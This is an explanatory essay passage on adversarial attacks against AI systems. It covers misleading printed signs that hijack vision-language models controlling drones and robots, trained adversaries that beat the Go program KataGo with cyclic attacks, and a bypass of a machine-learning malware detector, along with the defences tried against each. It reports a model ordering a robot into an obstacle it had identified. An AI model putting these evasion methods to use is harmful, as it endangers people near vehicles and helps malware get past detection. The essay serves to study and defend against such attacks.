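The table shows how often the models gave the attacker's chosen answer. The first three rows cover pictures that the search had not used. The last two cover tests with a small robotic vehicle and signs printed on paper.

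| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| CloudTrack | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| DriveLM | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

On DriveLM, InternVL gave the attacker's answer 33.1% of the time without any sign and 51.3% of the time with one. The sign therefore changed only about 27% of the answers that weren't already what the attacker wanted, compared with about 82% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o made fewer dangerous choices than InternVL without a sign and many more with one. Burbano and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o reads text better, which helps a sign work in unfamiliar pictures.

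In the robot test, a second vehicle blocked the way, so the right command was to stop. The signs kept most of their effect on GPT-4o despite poor lighting, distortion and changes of position. For the runs without an attack, the researchers removed the objects that had carried the signs, so the comparison doesn't show what a blank sheet of paper would have done. The sheet itself probably explains little of the effect, since GPT-4o's explanation mentioned the words on the sign.

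Burbano and colleagues also ran the landing task in AirSim, a flight simulator, where the drone kept taking pictures as it moved. It chose the clear roof in every run without a sign, but when there was a sign, it chose the roof covered in debris in 92% of runs.

The CHAI paper compares its attack with SceneTAP, an earlier one in which a vision-language model chooses misleading text and where to place it in each picture. On the pictures used in CHAI's search, CHAI succeeded against GPT-4o 72.8% of the time on landing and 92% on CloudTrack, compared with 6.3% and 77% for SceneTAP. Some of this advantage comes from extra attempts, because CHAI tests many signs on the target and keeps the best, while SceneTAP makes a single proposal. Extra attempts also explain some of the differences in success rates between text jailbreaks.

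An attacker who knows exactly which picture the drone will take can do better still by optimising a sign for that picture. Such signs worked 84.4% of the time on the landing pictures they were optimised for, but only 48.4% of the time on new ones. Signs optimised for many pictures at once worked almost as often on new pictures (71.4%) as on the original ones (72.8%).

The wording generally mattered more than the colours. With optimised colours but poorly chosen words, the attack's success rate on GPT-4o was 6.3% for landing and zero for CloudTrack. With phrases from the search in plain colours, it was 25.5% and 86.5%. Colour seems to have made a large difference to landing, where the full attack raised the success rate from 25.5% to 72.8%. Part of that increase could come from a better phrase, because the plain-colour test apparently covered every phrase on the list, while the full attack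 used the best combination it had found.

In simulated rain, the signs worked 62.5% of the time on InternVL in the landing task, up from 52.2%. This result is harder to judge because Burbano and colleagues don't report how often InternVL chose the wrong roof in the rain without a sign. The increase may have come from the rain making the model worse at the task.

All of these were research systems, not production cars. The researchers added the signs digitally to the DriveLM pictures and simulated the drones, and the only physical vehicle was a small robot. The models are from 2024. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) reasonably warns that self-driving cars may be vulnerable, but the CHAI researchers didn't test any. Attacks on sign recognition also looked much weaker once Wang and colleagues tested them on real cars.

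### Crossing a boundary and being believed

The stickers mean nothing to a person, but they push the classifier's scores across the boundary between "stop" and a speed limit. The classifier's weights determine where that boundary lies, so an attacker needs either the weights or a substitute model similar enough that stickers designed to fool it also fool the classifier. The attacker also needs physical access to the sign.

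A CHAI sign works because the model reads it correctly. On the robot, GPT-4o identified the obstacle and noted that moving forward could cause a collision, but still ordered the vehicle forward because it took the sign to mean that the way was clear. The model had made no perception error that a better camera or a more robust encoder could correct. The attacker can place the sign anywhere in view, without touching an existing road sign. In one example, the model followed the attacker's sign even though a real stop sign was also visible.

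Models have only fairly recently become able to read text in images well enough to be misled by it. In *Empirical Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models against Goal Hijacking*, Kimura, Tanaka and colleagues (2024) drew instructions on images and redirected GPT-4V to a different task 15.8% of the time. They found that the attack required the model to be good at both recognising characters and following instructions.

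Optimised pixels did worse than words in Burbano and colleagues' comparison. The team computed a patch for the landing task with full access to LLaVA-v1.6, an open model. The patch succeeded 10% of the time when it covered 5.5% of the picture, and 40% when it covered 64%. LLaVA is not one of the models in the table, so these numbers don't measure how much better a written sign would be. An attacker might still prefer a sign, because the 40% rate came from a patch covering most of the drone's view, which few people could hang.

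People can also read a written sign, which is a disadvantage for the attacker. But Burbano and colleagues found examples in which DriveLM turned left in response to a sign in Chinese, Spanish, or a mixture of Spanish and English, which many bystanders in an English-speaking city might not understand. An attacker could also display the message on a screen and clear it afterwards.

Following written instructions is only part of the weakness, as it was with the misleading captions on surgical videos. The CloudTrack test used a false label on a car and the AirSim test used a sign that falsely described the roof as safe, and neither gave an instruction.

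### Repairing each system

The correct label for a stop sign doesn't depend on where the car is going or who put up the sign, so a developer knows the right answer for every photograph of a stop sign with stickers and can use these photographs for adversarial training. The training may not protect against new kinds of sticker. Memory adds protection against hiding attacks without changing the classifier, and a manufacturer could also compare detections with a map of known signs, if the map is up to date.

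The wording of a message doesn't show whether a vehicle should follow it, because the same words might come from a road worker directing traffic round an accident or from someone trying to cause one. Burbano and colleagues considered requiring vehicles to authenticate instructions, but concluded that this suits closed settings, such as a household with a few known members, and not public streets or disaster zones, where the person holding the sign may be a stranger. Removing text from the pictures would block the attack but also stop the vehicle from reading legitimate signs. The researchers suggest research into filters, further training and provable defences, but tested none of them.

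A simpler measure would be to give the vehicle a separate collision check that the language model can't override, similar to the permission limits on software agents. This check could have stopped the robot, because the obstacle was in plain view, but it wouldn't help with a drone that follows the wrong car.

*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes a driving model that was ordered to go straight ahead but turned right because of a roadside advertisement. The model also drove past a genuine "Road Closed" sign. The paper proposes a defence that compares the text with the rest of the scene. In a drone-landing example, this defence rejected a misleading sign because people were visible on the roof. The check helps when the camera can see the danger, but a road-closure sign often refers to something beyond the next bend. A vehicle that obeyed only signs it could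 confirm from the scene would drive past such a sign.

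## A Go program beaten by a much weaker opponent

A Go program receives the exact position of every stone, and its opponent can only make legal moves, so it avoids the bad angles and poor light that can affect a car's camera. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. But Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that beat KataGo in 97% of games, even though it lost to novices (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022; presented at ICML 2023).

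### The game and the program

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a board, usually 19 lines by 19. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty intersections next to it are its liberties. A player captures a group by occupying its last liberty. The game ends when both players pass in a row, and whoever controls more of the board wins. A weaker player may start with extra stones, called a handicap.

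KataGo's neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. It learned both from games that KataGo played against itself. The network alone plays like a weak professional. KataGo becomes much stronger by adding a search, which builds a tree of possible continuations. On each trip through the tree, called a visit, the program starts from the current position and repeatedly picks the move c with the highest value of

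V(c) + α × π(c) × √(S − 1) / (1 + S(c)).

V(c) is the average estimate for the positions already explored after move c, and π(c) is the network's probability for that move. S is the size of the tree below the present position, including that position, and S(c) is the size of the part that starts with c. α is a constant. On the opponent's turns in the tree, KataGo picks the move that looks worst for itself. When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates the position and KataGo adds it to the tree. After a set number of visits, KataGo usually plays the move it has explored most.

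The search can correct many of the network's mistakes, but it relies on the network to guide which moves it explores. Suppose the tree holds 4,096 positions below the current one, α is 1, and two moves have the same estimated value. A routine move with a probability of 0.5 accounts for 2,000 of the positions, and a surprising move with a probability of 0.0001 accounts for none. The second term is 0.5 × 64/2,001, or 0.016, for the routine move and 0.0064 for the surprising one. The program therefore explores the routine move again, even if the surprising one would save the game.

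Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo becomes stronger than the best human players at about 128 visits per move. For scale, Korea JoongAng Daily reports in *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* that KataGo can evaluate 26,000 variations in 20 seconds.

### Training against a frozen copy

The attacker is a smaller network that runs its own search. Wang and colleagues started it from random weights and had it play about a million games against frozen copies of KataGo. It trained only on its own moves, so it learned to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When its search reached one of KataGo's turns, it queried KataGo's own network for the reply. This is gray-box access because the attacker has no access to the network's weights.

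An attacker that starts out playing randomly would lose every game against a superhuman opponent and learn slowly. The researchers therefore trained the attacker first against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved to a stronger one whenever the attacker was winning more than half its games. Once the attacker reached the latest version, they raised KataGo's search in steps, from one visit to 131,072.

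The researchers' first attacker got KataGo, playing without search, to pass while behind on points, then passed too, which ended the game. Human players would have removed the attacker's hopeless stones before counting, but KataGo lost under the computer rules it had trained on and the researchers had set it to use. The attacker won 99.9% of games after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo, but it failed once KataGo used even 32 visits of search.

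Wang and colleagues then wrote a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result. The attacker lost every game against the patched program. But the rule created a new weakness, because Go has standoffs in which whoever moves first loses stones and the right choice is to pass. Another attacker learned to set up these standoffs. When the researchers repeated the attacker's original training against the patched program, they found a much more serious weakness, which KataGo also had without the patch.

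### The ring that KataGo misjudges

The new attacker starts with a small group, often a square of four stones, in a place where it seems certain to die. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that link up into a ring. Over the next hundred moves or so, the attacker surrounds the ring from outside. It then fills the ring's liberties and captures it, which is usually enough to decide the game. Wang and colleagues call this a cyclic attack.

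In one analysed game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. It could have saved the ring with a simple move at any time until move 189, and a person who had played for a few months might have found one. In games like this, KataGo's estimate is typically over 99% for most of the game. It often collapses only one move before the capture, so an operator watching it would get no useful warning.

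To check that the ring was responsible, the researchers broke it by moving one or two stones or changing their colour, without affecting the best moves or the safety of any group. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the original and altered positions very differently. David Wu, KataGo's developer, suggested that the network evaluates groups that loop round and join themselves poorly, and such groups are rare in normal games.

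### What more search can do

The table shows how often the attacker beat KataGo without the passing rule. The attacker used 600 visits per move throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With only 50 games, the attacker's true win rate at 10 million visits could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. More search clearly helps KataGo, but far less than it does against normal opponents. Wang and colleagues estimate that 50 times as much search raised an earlier KataGo network's rating by 834 Elo points, a lead that predicts a 99% win rate against a previously equal opponent. Against the attacker, about 2,400 times as much search raised KataGo's win rate from 2.7% to 28%.

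Some of that improvement may come from the attacker's limits, since its search assumes that KataGo replies without looking ahead. So the researchers also tested KataGo on fixed positions. A Go expert on the team picked the last winnable position from each of ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of the ten positions.

Those games came from an early version of the attacker. The final version, which had trained against deeper searches, set longer traps. On average, 8.4 moves passed between KataGo's last chance to prevent the capture and the capture itself, compared with 6.4 for the early version. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, even a billion visits led to a losing move. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so extra search is a partial defence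 at best.

The attacker's training took about 2,223 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 graphics processor), which Wang and colleagues put at 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, gives 10% because it uses a higher estimate for KataGo. An attacker who instead repeated KataGo's own training would need 100% of the computation to produce a program of equal strength, which would win half its games against KataGo.

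### A weak player that people can copy

Wang and colleagues put the attacker on KGS, an online Go server, for a month. After more than 2,300 games against the public, it had a rank of about 17 kyu, the level of a novice. A member of the team who was new to Go also beat it. The attacker chose its moves as if its opponents would play like KataGo, which put it at some disadvantage against people, but the researchers doubt that modeling human play more accurately would have helped much.

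Beginners beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. Elo ratings can't represent this circle because they give each player a single number for strength. The attacker's losses to beginners also show that it hadn't found an easier way to become good at Go.

Without further training, the attacker won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat these programs.

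The strategy transferred much better when people used it. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot that was then the strongest on KGS. He won again after giving the bot nine handicap stones. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and Tencent's FineArt.

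This largely answers the objection that the attack depended on unusual access. Access does seem to have mattered for finding the weakness, because enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019 and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited it before. But anyone can get the same access by downloading KataGo, and a person who has learned the strategy needs no access, even against a program whose code is secret. The assumption that the target never changes is a more serious limitation. An operator who kept updating the program as it lost might stop an attacker who was still learning, and Tseng and colleagues suggest research into such defences.

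### Three attempts at a repair

Since December 2022, Wu has started a small share of KataGo's training games from positions taken from cyclic attacks, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version at 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained it further against the repaired versions, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

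Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two other defences. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. In the other, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suggested that this might stop it from evaluating large rings correctly.

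The table shows new attacks on each defended program. The last column compares the attacker's total training, including that of any earlier attacker it was built from, with the target's.

| Defence | Target's visits | Attack | Win rate | Relative training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen positions, December 2023 | 512 | Gift | 91% | 6% |
| Chosen positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | Cyclic | 65% | 13% |
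| Chosen positions, December 2023 | 65,536 | Cyclic | 27% | 13% |
| Chosen positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | Cyclic | 75% | 9% |
| Chosen positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | Cyclic | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | 512 | Cyclic, new attacker | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds | 4,096 | Cyclic, last round's attacker | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | 65,536 | Cyclic, last round's attacker | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | Cyclic | 78% | 467% |

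In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones. KataGo then can't take a stone back, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position, and one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. Wu added examples of this attack and of the newer cyclic attack to KataGo's training in February 2024. The May 2024 version still lost most of its games to an attacker that built a larger, oblong ring. Tseng and colleagues had adapted this attacker from the 2023 one using only 293 more GPU-days, or 0.7% of the computation spent on KataGo by then.

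The nine rounds made KataGo good at stopping attacks it had already trained against. It quickly learned to beat each round's attacker more than 95% of the time at 256 visits. But small changes to the ring, such as a different group inside it, were enough to defeat the program, although people find all the variants about equally easy to stop. The rounds made attacks that use little compute harder. The new attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. The training also weakened KataGo's ordinary play, and it lost 66% of its games to the original, undefended version when both used 4,096 visits.

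The vision transformer result is strong evidence that convolution isn't the only cause. Even the original attacker, which had not trained against this program, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. However, the program was weaker than KataGo and needed 32,768 visits to reach the level of top humans. Its training was also short, which explains the 467%. Adapting the original attacker took about 409 GPU-days of extra training, compared with 563 GPU-days to train the program itself. Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that a much larger transformer might do better.

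They think the most likely remaining cause is self-play. A program that plays only against copies of itself rarely sees a ring under attack, so its misjudgements of rings go uncorrected. They propose training against a varied population of opponents, but haven't tested this on KataGo.

A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum post about the attack, asked whether KataGo had one or two bugs that training could remove, or whether each repair would always leave another weakness. The later results suggest an answer in between. Most of the successful attacks are variants of the same cyclic attack, so the number of separate faults may be small. But KataGo seems to learn each variant individually, which means removing even one fault could require very many examples. In the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them.

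### KataGo in 2026

The newest KataGo version that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and KataGo's training has continued since then. Later evidence is much weaker. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) mentions the attacks among the known imperfections of Go programs, but it cites the earlier research without testing them again.

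Ke Jie, an eight-time world champion, claimed in an August 2026 livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by pretending to be terrible at the game, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. He described confusing moves that the program follows until it collapses, according to the Chinese news report *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (凤凰网, 2026). This sounds like the cyclic attack, but the report mentions only AlphaGo, which is a decade old, and a livestream remark can't establish that a current version of KataGo is vulnerable.

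KataGo is clearly strong in ordinary play. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) describes this as the first official series win by a human over KataGo under that format. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* reports that Shin had asked for the stones because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game". He played for territory and won one large fight, and the reports mention no cyclic attack. Pelrine, who is not a professional, had beaten an older version while giving it a nine-stone handicap.

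### Why high average strength hid the weakness

Average strength measures how well a program plays against the opponents it usually meets. Suppose KataGo wins 99.9% of games against ordinary players but 3% against a cyclic attack, and that one opponent in 100,000 uses the attack. The attack would lower KataGo's average win rate by about 0.001 percentage points, and a tester who played 10,000 games against randomly chosen opponents would have about a 10% chance of seeing it. An attacker could use it in every game and reduce KataGo's win rate to 3%.

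KataGo had a weakness that its results against people and other programs did not reveal. There was good reason to expect self-play training to prevent this, because it already pits a program against an opponent looking for weaknesses, and an idealised form of it provably converges to a strategy that nobody can exploit. KataGo's training fell far short of that ideal.

KataGo is the clearest example of depth among the systems so far. Its only task is to win, and one strategy makes it lose nearly every game, even when it searches far more than it needs to beat any human. By contrast, many of the chatbot jailbreaks worked on only some requests, and the stickers on stop signs mostly failed on production cars. Retraining KataGo made the weakness harder to exploit but did not remove it, at least until 2024. A narrow system can also have several weaknesses. Attacks using passing, standoffs, rings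 and gifts each defeated some version of KataGo, although the only harmful result an attacker could achieve was a win.

### How far the result applies to other systems

Wang and colleagues concede that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. A Go attacker has a hundred or more moves in which to build a position that KataGo has rarely seen, while someone attacking a sign recogniser has to succeed with a few pictures. Go programs also learn mainly from their own games, whereas developers train classifiers and language models on material from many sources. So KataGo's weakness to the ring doesn't imply that other kinds of AI system have a similar hidden fault.

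Tseng and colleagues argue that a Go program should have been one of the easier AI systems to secure. It plays far better than people, an opponent has few legal moves to choose from, and the researchers knew exactly which attack they wanted to stop. If defences fail there, the researchers expect more open-ended systems to be harder still to secure. This is plausible, but a Go program has to make a move, and one bad move can lose the game, whereas a chatbot's developer can, for example, block a suspicious answer or ask a person to confirm an action.

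The repaired KataGo looked secure against the original attacker but lost again once the attacker could adapt, as happened with the pop-up detector SnapGuard. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar result for a neural network that helps correct errors in quantum computers. Adversarial training cut an attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%, while accuracy on normal data fell from about 96% to 94.5%. A new attacker trained from scratch against the repaired network then found a different weak point.

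## A malware detector evaded by adding harmless content

In July 2019, two researchers at Skylight Cyber, an Australian security company, reported that the malware detector in CylancePROTECT had accepted most of the malicious files to which they added harmless content from a trusted program. They did not rewrite the malware itself. They found the method by studying how the detector scored files, whereas the attack on KataGo required training an opponent.

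### How the detector scored files

CylancePROTECT is an antivirus product that uses machine learning to detect malicious programs. Its vendor, BlackBerry Cylance (2019), describes two main stages. A parser extracts features, which can be anything measurable about the file, and an algorithm computes a score from them. Traditional antivirus software compares files with a list of known malware, so it can miss new variants. A detector that scores features can recognise a new variant by its resemblance to older malware, but it may also count some features as evidence that a file is harmless.

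CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, attributes the bypass to the detector's heavy reliance on particular details. The product combined several models and had some unusual design choices that let it recognise trusted software. SC Media suggests that Cylance wanted to avoid false alarms about one program. But the details typical of that program lowered a file's score so much that they could outweigh malicious features in the same file.

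The method worked on all of the top ten malware samples of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger set of 384, according to the Skylight post quoted in TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*. CERT/CC puts the success rate at about 85%, and Cylance reported 50% in its own tests. With 384 files, the gap between Skylight's and Cylance's results is too large to be chance, so they probably used different malware or different standards for success. CERT/CC points out that an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

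### A worked example

Suppose a detector adds up the weights below and raises an alarm if the total is 5 or more. The weights are invented.

| Feature of the file | Weight |
|---|---|
| Contains functions for encrypting other files | +4 |
| Hides part of its own code | +3 |
| Contains the address of an unknown server | +2 |
| Each detail typical of trusted software | −0.5 |

Ransomware with the first three features scores 9. If its author adds nine details typical of trusted software, the score falls to 9 − 9 × 0.5 = 4.5, and the alarm doesn't go off. The ransomware can still encrypt files, and the detector still registers all three malicious features. As with adversarial images, many small contributions add up to a large change in the score.

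Real linear detectors can fail in the same way. In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) attacked one that gave weights to about 67,000 short byte sequences. Knowing all the weights, they got every malicious file past it by adding only the 41 most harmless-looking sequences. Evading two spam filters took even fewer additions, seven words for one and four for the other. Adding harmless content also worked against CylancePROTECT, even though it used a neural network, in which features can interact in more complicated ways.

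### The vendor's fix

BlackBerry Cylance denied that Skylight had found a universal bypass and said the technique got past one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. The company changed the parser to detect tampering, strengthened the model to detect when certain features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

In the worked example, removing a feature means setting its weight to zero. Limiting its influence could mean capping the total deduction for harmless details at 2 points, so the ransomware would score at least 7.

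CERT/CC expected the patch to stop the specific content Skylight had used, but thought the remaining features would "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It based this on attacks against image classifiers and said it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files would make tampering harder.

BlackBerry Cylance then asked SE Labs, an independent testing company, to attack the updated product with Skylight's technique and some others. BlackBerry Cylance's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reports that the product's machine-learning component detected every altered file. The announcement doesn't state how many files were tested or whether SE Labs looked for new weaknesses in the updated model, as Skylight had in the old one. The result is therefore better evidence that the fix stopped known techniques than that it would stop a determined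 attacker.

### Scores that can't go down

A more thorough repair follows a principle that Kouzemtchenko (2018), in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, takes from earlier work. Adding functions to malware should never make a detector consider it harmless. A monotonic classifier enforces this. If x and x′ are the feature values of two files and f is the score, then

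f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ for every feature i.

An attacker who can only add features can't lower the score. In a linear detector, forbidding negative weights is enough to guarantee this. The details typical of trusted software then have a weight of zero, and the ransomware scores 9 no matter how many of them its author adds.

The monotonic detector also loses information it needs to classify legitimate files. Suppose a legitimate backup program gets 6 points for encrypting files and contacting a server the detector doesn't know, but also has four details typical of trusted software. The original detector gives it a score of 4 and accepts it. The monotonic detector gives it a score of 6 and raises a false alarm. The developer could raise the threshold to 7, but the detector would then miss malware that scores 6.

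Fleshman and colleagues measured this drawback on the byte-sequence detector and on MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes. The last two columns are for unaltered files.

| Detector | Attacks that succeeded | Accuracy | Malware detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 95.4% | 94.1% | 97.2% |
| MalConv, no negative weights | 0.6% | 89.4% | 88.8% |
| Byte sequences | 100% | 95.5% | 98.7% |
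| Byte sequences, no negative weights | 0% | 91.1% | 88.5% |

Restricting MalConv lowered its accuracy by less than 5 percentage points, but quadrupled the share of ordinary malware it missed, from 2.8% to 11.2%. Whether the restriction is worthwhile depends on how many attackers would otherwise add harmless content. Fleshman and colleagues suggest a detector that normally uses the unrestricted model and switches to the restricted one when there are signs of an attack, though attackers could then target the switch.

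### When adding content lowers a feature

The 0.6% of attacks that succeeded on the restricted MalConv reveal a gap in the guarantee. MalConv fills the unused space after a short file with a padding symbol, and it had learned to score this symbol as slightly suspicious. Adding content replaced some of the padding and so removed a suspicious feature, and random bytes worked just as well. Fleshman and colleagues proposed a simple correction, but *Mal2GCN* (2021) cites later studies that found the restricted MalConv still vulnerable to added content.

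*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) proves that a monotonic classifier resists every change available to the attacker if none of those changes can lower a feature's value. Counts usually meet this condition when the attacker can only add content, but proportions don't. If a certain byte makes up 30% of a file and the attacker doubles the file's length with other bytes, that byte's share falls to 15%. EMBER, a widely used set of features for Windows programs, includes such proportions.

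Gimenez and colleagues compared EMBER with 40 features they chose because the values are hard to lower without the malware's source code. They ran eight attacks on 200 malicious files that each detector had correctly identified. Robustness is the share of files that no attack got past the detector. AUC is the probability that a random malicious file scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 50%. All four detectors use gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees.

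| Features | Monotonic | AUC | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | No | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| EMBER | Yes | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| 40 chosen features | No | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| 40 chosen features | Yes | 76.2% | 100% |

On EMBER, the monotonic rule reduced accuracy and gave no protection. With the 40 chosen features, the detector was already almost fully robust without the rule. Adding it lowered AUC by 16 points and stopped only the last 1% of evasions. The rule does provide a guarantee that a test can't, since each attack had only 60 seconds per file and an attacker with more time might have done better.

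### The altered file still has to run

Unlike someone altering an image, a malware author can add megabytes of content, because few people look at a program's bytes. But the malware must still run, and changing an arbitrary byte is likely to break it.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, distinguish attacks on a detector's feature values from attacks on the real object, which they call problem-space attacks. A gradient might show that a file would pass if feature 12 fell and feature 80 rose. That doesn't tell the attacker how to write a working program with those values, and code that changes one feature often changes others as a side effect. The paper sets out four constraints on problem-space attacks:

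- The attacker has to be able to make the change automatically. Adding code is often possible where removing it isn't.
- The altered object has to keep its function. For malware, this means it still does the damage.
- It has to look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- It has to survive processing that doesn't involve machine learning, such as a tool that deletes unused code.

The stickers on stop signs had to meet similar constraints.

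Pierazzi and colleagues built an attack on Android malware detectors that meets all four constraints. It copies working code from harmless apps into a malicious one and ensures that code never runs. They tested it on DREBIN, a linear detector, and on Sec-SVM, a version of DREBIN that spreads its weights more evenly so an attacker has to change more features. They had full knowledge of both detectors.

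Every app that the attack produced got past the detector it targeted, not counting apps on which the copying software crashed. Pierazzi and colleagues installed the altered apps on an emulator and found that they still opened, but this test doesn't show that every malicious function still worked. Most of the alterations took less than 100 seconds.

Sec-SVM forced the attacker to change more features, but this made little practical difference, because one piece of copied code can change many features at once. A tester who counted altered features would therefore have judged Sec-SVM much safer than it was. Sec-SVM also detected fewer malicious apps before any attack, finding 4,108 of the 5,952 in the test set, compared with 5,330 for DREBIN.

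### Newer detectors and newer malware

Attacks that add content still work on many detectors. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) trained 30 detectors on the same files from 2017 or earlier and compared them in three tests. The first column below gives the F1 score, which penalises both missed malware and false alarms, on files from the same period. The second gives the F1 score on files from 2019 to 2022. The third is roughly the share of altered malware that the detector still caught, averaged over changes ranging from a few bytes to megabytes.

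| Detector | Same period | Later files | Altered malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees on EMBER | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| BBDnn, a neural network on raw bytes | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| MalConv | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| NGramConv, a neural network on raw bytes | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| ResNet18, which treats the file as an image | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 |

Judged by the first column alone, these detectors are almost equally good. The most robust one relies on features that malware experts designed, and it also did best on later files. Another 24 detectors had mathematical guarantees against small changes, but none scored above 0.62 on altered malware. Even those scores may be too high, because attacking these detectors directly took too much computation, so the researchers used files built to evade other detectors.

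The decline on later files is an effect of concept drift, a change over time in the files that a detector sees. *Trident* (2026) attributes drift in malware largely to attackers adapting to new defences. The usual remedy, retraining the detector on recent files labelled by experts, works but is slow and expensive. EXE-Bench never retrained its detectors, so a product with regular updates should do better than the results in the second column. The later files also came from a different collection, which may explain part of the decline.

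Defences against known attacks have improved. Gimenez and colleagues trained detectors on 1,033 altered files, and about 95% of attacks then failed, with almost no loss of accuracy. They didn't build new attacks to defeat the retrained detectors. Earlier studies cited in *Mal2GCN* found that training on altered files protects a detector against the method used to create them but leaves it vulnerable to new methods. Similarly, KataGo learned to stop familiar cyclic attacks but lost to variants.

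### One detector in many organisations

A malware author who found the weakness in CylancePROTECT could use it against every organisation that relied on the same model. Suppose 1,000 organisations use different detectors, each with an independent 5% chance of containing an easily exploited flaw. On average, about 50 organisations would be exposed. If they all used the same detector, the average would be the same, but there would be a 5% chance that all 1,000 were exposed and a 95% chance that none were. Attackers also have more reason to study a detector that protects so many targets.

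A shared detector also lets the vendor repair every copy at once. Skylight published its findings on 18 July without first warning Cylance (Loeb, 2019, *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*). By 21 July, Cylance had fixed the scoring on its own servers, and it planned to update customers' computers automatically over the next few days.

CERT/CC advised organisations to add other defences, such as scanning at the email server or web proxy, and advised vendors to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning. If an altered file has an 85% chance of getting past the detector and an independent 20% chance of getting past an email filter, it has a 17% chance of getting past both. If the email filter uses the same model as the detector, the chance could still be 85%.

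Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, tested how well layers of detection work together. They built a system that first compares each file with signatures of known malware, then scores its contents, and finally runs it in an emulator and scores its behaviour. In the most robust version, signatures stopped about 75% of attacks, partly because the content added to disguise a file sometimes matched a signature itself. When the attacker knew the signatures and avoided content that matched them, the signatures stopped only about 25%.

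That version was also slow, taking at least four seconds per file on average, because every harmless program had to go through the emulator. Faster versions accepted a file at once if the second layer rated it harmless with high confidence, so malware that received such a rating never reached the third layer. The quickest version to train detected about 96% of ordinary malware with about 1% false alarms, but its third layer stopped almost none of the altered files that passed the first two. The researchers had trained that third layer on only 3,373 reports of program behaviour, compared with 67,611 for the most robust version.

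The attacks in this study changed only the contents of files, not their behaviour. Real malware can also detect that it is running in a test environment and delay its malicious actions until it reaches a victim's computer, so the third layer may protect less in practice than it did here.

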